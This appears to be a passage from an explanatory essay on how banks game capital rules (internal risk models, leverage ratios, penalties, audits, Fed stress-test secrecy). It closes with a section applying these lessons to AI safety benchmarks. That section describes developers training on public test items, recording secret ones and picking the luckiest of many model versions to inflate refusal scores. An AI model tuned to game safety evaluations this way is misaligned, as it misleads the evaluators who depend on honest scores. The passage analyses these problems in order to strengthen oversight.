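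The US proposal would remove internal models for credit risk, which would end the incentive to understate default probabilities for capital purposes. It would keep models for market risk, but without the floor (Jones Day, *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*, 2026). Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who voted against the package, points out that the standard calculation would become a cap instead of a floor (*Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, 2026). The next table assumes that a bank has only market risk and that the standard calculation gives $100 million.

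| Figure from the bank's model | Result with a 72.5% floor | Result with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $72.5 million | $50 million |
| $90 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| $130 million | $130 million | $100 million |

With the cap, a bank gains from every reduction below $100 million and loses nothing if its model produces a higher figure. That might encourage banks to build models, since they can't end up worse off, but they also gain most from lenient ones. Barr fears that other countries will drop the floor too. He also objects to a smaller penalty for risks that have too few market prices to model properly.

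### The leverage ratio as a second number

The leverage ratio is a backstop in case the models are wrong. It treats all assets alike, so $100 million of government bonds needs as much capital as $100 million of loans to struggling companies. A bank short of capital under this rule has a reason to sell the bonds and keep the loans. It can also shrink its balance sheet on reporting dates.

American regulators loosened the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio for the largest banks in November 2025, saying they wanted to make the market for US government bonds more resilient. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, Barr (2025) supported that aim but doubted that the change would achieve it. He argued that the change, which by his figure reduced required capital by $219 billion at the bank level, weakened the ratio as a backstop.

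*Math Gone Mad* (Dowd, 2014), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, proposes that Congress ban regulators from using risk models and set a conservative capital ratio instead. Dowd cites Berkowitz and O'Brien's comparison of six American banks' VaR models with a much simpler statistical model that used only each bank's past trading results. The simpler model adjusted better when markets became volatile.

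This is good evidence that a complicated model isn't necessarily more accurate. It doesn't show that a ratio ignoring risk would be safer, because the simple model also measured risk. Supervisors could use a simple model as a check, since the bank would have little control over its assumptions. But it would miss the risk at a desk whose rare losses had not yet happened.

### Penalties for bad forecasts

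A regulator can also let a bank choose its model and make it pay later if losses exceed the forecast too often. Cuoco and Liu (2006) studied a rule of this kind. As Mariathasan and colleagues summarise it, their model predicts that the rule can both reduce risk-taking and induce honest reports, provided that the threat of higher capital requirements in the future is strong enough. In rough terms, a bank reports honestly if:

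value of capital saved now < chance of a penalty × value of capital lost later

The 1996 Basel rules show how hard it is to meet this condition. The table shows how many exceptions a bank can expect in a year if its true one-day VaR is $10 million and its losses follow a normal curve.

| Reported VaR | Exceptions in 250 days | Requirement before any penalty | Multiplier after the penalty | Requirement after the penalty |
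|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.5 | $95 million | 3.00 | $95 million |
| $8 million | 8 | $76 million | 3.75 | $95 million |
| $5 million | 31 | $47 million | 4.00 | $63 million |

A bank that reports $8 million needs $19 million less capital than an honest bank until the exceptions accumulate, and the same amount afterwards. It also has about a one in ten chance of staying in the green zone for the year. If it starts to report $10 million after being caught, the multiplier of 3.75 still applies for a while and its requirement rises to $119 million, so it has a reason to keep under-reporting.

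A bank that reports half its true VaR gets an even lower capital requirement under the formula, because the multiplier stops at four. The supervisor's power to withdraw approval for the model should deter the bank from doing this.

Delay weakens the penalty further, because capital may be cheaper by the time the penalty arrives, and a bank that fails before then never pays it. Suppose capital is scarce and the bank would pay 20 cents a year for each extra dollar of it. Saving $19 million of capital for a year is then worth $3.8 million. If capital costs only 5 cents a year per dollar when the penalty arrives, an extra requirement of $24 million for a year costs $1.2 million.

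The bank data fit this account fairly well, since banks under-reported mainly when they were short of capital in the crisis or already likely to pay a penalty. Larger and faster penalties should help, but they would also punish a greater number of honest banks for bad luck. A penalty that depends on the number of exceptions also still encourages banks to have fewer, larger losses.

### Audits

An audit can catch a false report before the losses happen. Prescott (2004) and Blum (2008) analysed banks that know more about their own risk than the regulator does. Mariathasan and colleagues note that both saw a need for additional policies to make banks report truthfully, such as a leverage requirement or audits that depend on what a bank reports.

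Suppose a risky bank gains $20 million by claiming to be safe, and an audit always discovers the lie. If the fine is $100 million, then to make lying unprofitable the regulator must audit more than 20% of the banks that claim to be safe. It needn't audit banks that say they are risky, because a bank gains nothing by falsely claiming to be risky.

If the bank has only $25 million to lose, a fine above that amount adds no deterrence, and the regulator must audit more than 80%. A leverage requirement, which Blum argues for, addresses this problem by making the bank hold some capital whatever it reports. The bank then gains less from lying and has more to lose. If its gain falls to $10 million and it has $50 million to lose, auditing just over 20% is again enough.

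Real auditors don't always find the problem, and may not act when they do. Colliard (2019) adds that a national supervisor may tolerate biased models because other countries would bear part of the cost of a failure. A supranational supervisor has less reason to do so. But according to Carletti and colleagues, large differences between the policies of central and local supervisors can lead banks to hold riskier portfolios.

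Some evidence suggests that audits find or prevent distortion. The European Central Bank reviewed banks' internal models and reported in 2021 that modelling choices contributed to capital requirements that were too low. William Coen, a former secretary general of the Basel Committee, has called for external auditors to assess banks' risk weights.

In the hedge fund data, the suspicious shortage of small losses disappeared in the three months before an audit. This suggests that audits influence managers, but that managers may behave better only when they expect one. Unannounced audits would make it harder to time good behaviour in this way. Banks might also copy whichever models auditors readily accept, and so share the same blind spots. Mariathasan and colleagues cite recent evidence that banks' modelling choices are already converging.

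### Should a stress test be secret?

The Federal Reserve runs its own stress test of large American banks. It estimates how much capital each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the result determines an extra capital requirement called the stress capital buffer. Banks can't choose the models, and for years they couldn't see them in full.

Suppose a published model assumes that two kinds of loan would each lose 5% in the recession, but the second kind would really lose 12%. A bank can move $10 billion from the first to the second and still show a loss of $500 million, while its true loss rises to $1.2 billion. If the model is secret, the bank doesn't know where the error is, although it may learn something from each year's results.

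Bank groups sued over the secrecy of the Federal Reserve's stress test models in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said this would serve due process and help avoid litigation (Federal Reserve (2025)). Another governor, Stephen Miran, argued that the test had never faced the scrutiny that publication would bring, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. Outsiders might find the faulty 5% assumption and get it corrected.

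Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, replies that banks will object to errors that raise their requirements but not to those that lower them. He expects banks to buy assets whose risk the models underestimate, and to use temporary hedges that they couldn't maintain in a crisis. If many banks rely on the same models, they may also crowd into the same assets. The proposal, he notes, accepted that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

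Barr also calculates that changing three of the models, as distinct from publishing them, would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Federal Reserve expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubts that the offset would last, because the income model relies partly on the industry's own estimates.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze the buffers until 2027 so that it could consider public comments before calculating new ones (Federal Reserve (2026)). Barr saw the freeze as a sign that the test was already stagnating (Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*). In the June test, the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since a 2020 reform (Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). This doesn't necessarily mean that the banks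 had become safer, because Barr had described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards and the final one was very similar.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September. It will now invite comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028, the buffer will depend on the average of two years' results. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and only the larger loss will count. A bank therefore gains little by preparing for one shock if the other hurts it.

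The Federal Reserve expects these changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. The new rules have not yet been used to set a buffer, so we can't tell how much banks will game them. The evidence from Europe, where banks lowered their projected losses by changing their own models, comes from a different kind of test.

Barr has suggested separating the capital buffer from the stress test (Orrick, *Fed's Barr calls for preserving 'dynamism' and 'credibility' in bank stress testing*, 2025). Banks would then have much less reason to prepare for the test, and supervisors could change the scenarios freely. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, also wants to use the test to find weaknesses rather than set capital. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, called Barr's approach poor policy and inconsistent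 with the law, according to Banking Dive. Separation would also leave the response to a bad result up to supervisors, who were slow to act on what they found at SVB.

### Unseen tests for AI systems

AI safety benchmarks involve a similar choice between openness and secrecy. If the questions are public, other researchers can find mistakes in them, but developers can train on them. Keeping the questions secret prevents such training only if evaluators also protect them during testing. If evaluators send the questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to record them.

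Even when test requests are kept secret, a developer can get an inflated score by testing many versions of a model and choosing the best. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions, each with a true refusal rate of 95%, on the same 410 secret requests. If their failures are independent, the best version will score around 97.5% by luck, although it is no safer than the others. Evaluators can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or by testing the chosen version on fresh requests.

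Scale AI's new maths problems, described earlier, are evidence that fresh questions can expose a model that has adapted to old ones. It is less certain that this method works as well for safety, because a new set of harmful requests may be harder to recognise. Testing an older model can help to separate the effect of tuning from the effect of harder requests. Suppose a model from before the first benchmark existed refuses 80% of the old requests and 78% of the new ones, while a recent model refuses 95% and 91%. The new set seems to be about two points harder, so only the other two points of the recent model's four-point drop suggest tuning.

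Another defence is to set a minimum for each measure instead of averaging them. A developer then can't make up for poor answers about violence by refusing more requests about hate. But if there are 20 independent tests and a safe model has a 5% chance of failing each one by bad luck, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Developers would reasonably ask to repeat a failed test, and unlimited repeats would let unsafe models pass too. Somebody also has to act on a failure. JPMorgan had several risk measures in 2012, but the trades continued despite more than 330 breaches.

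Outside evaluators can choose tests that the developer hasn't seen and examine what happens between tests. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding third-party evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Neither step has yet produced evidence that it makes safety scores more reliable.

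The research on banks suggests that, to succeed, evaluators need access to internal records and the power to publish an unwelcome result or impose a penalty that the developer can't easily absorb. They also need some freedom to choose when they audit. An annual audit on a known date would give a developer the same opportunity that hedge fund managers seem to have used, unless the auditors also examine the months in between.
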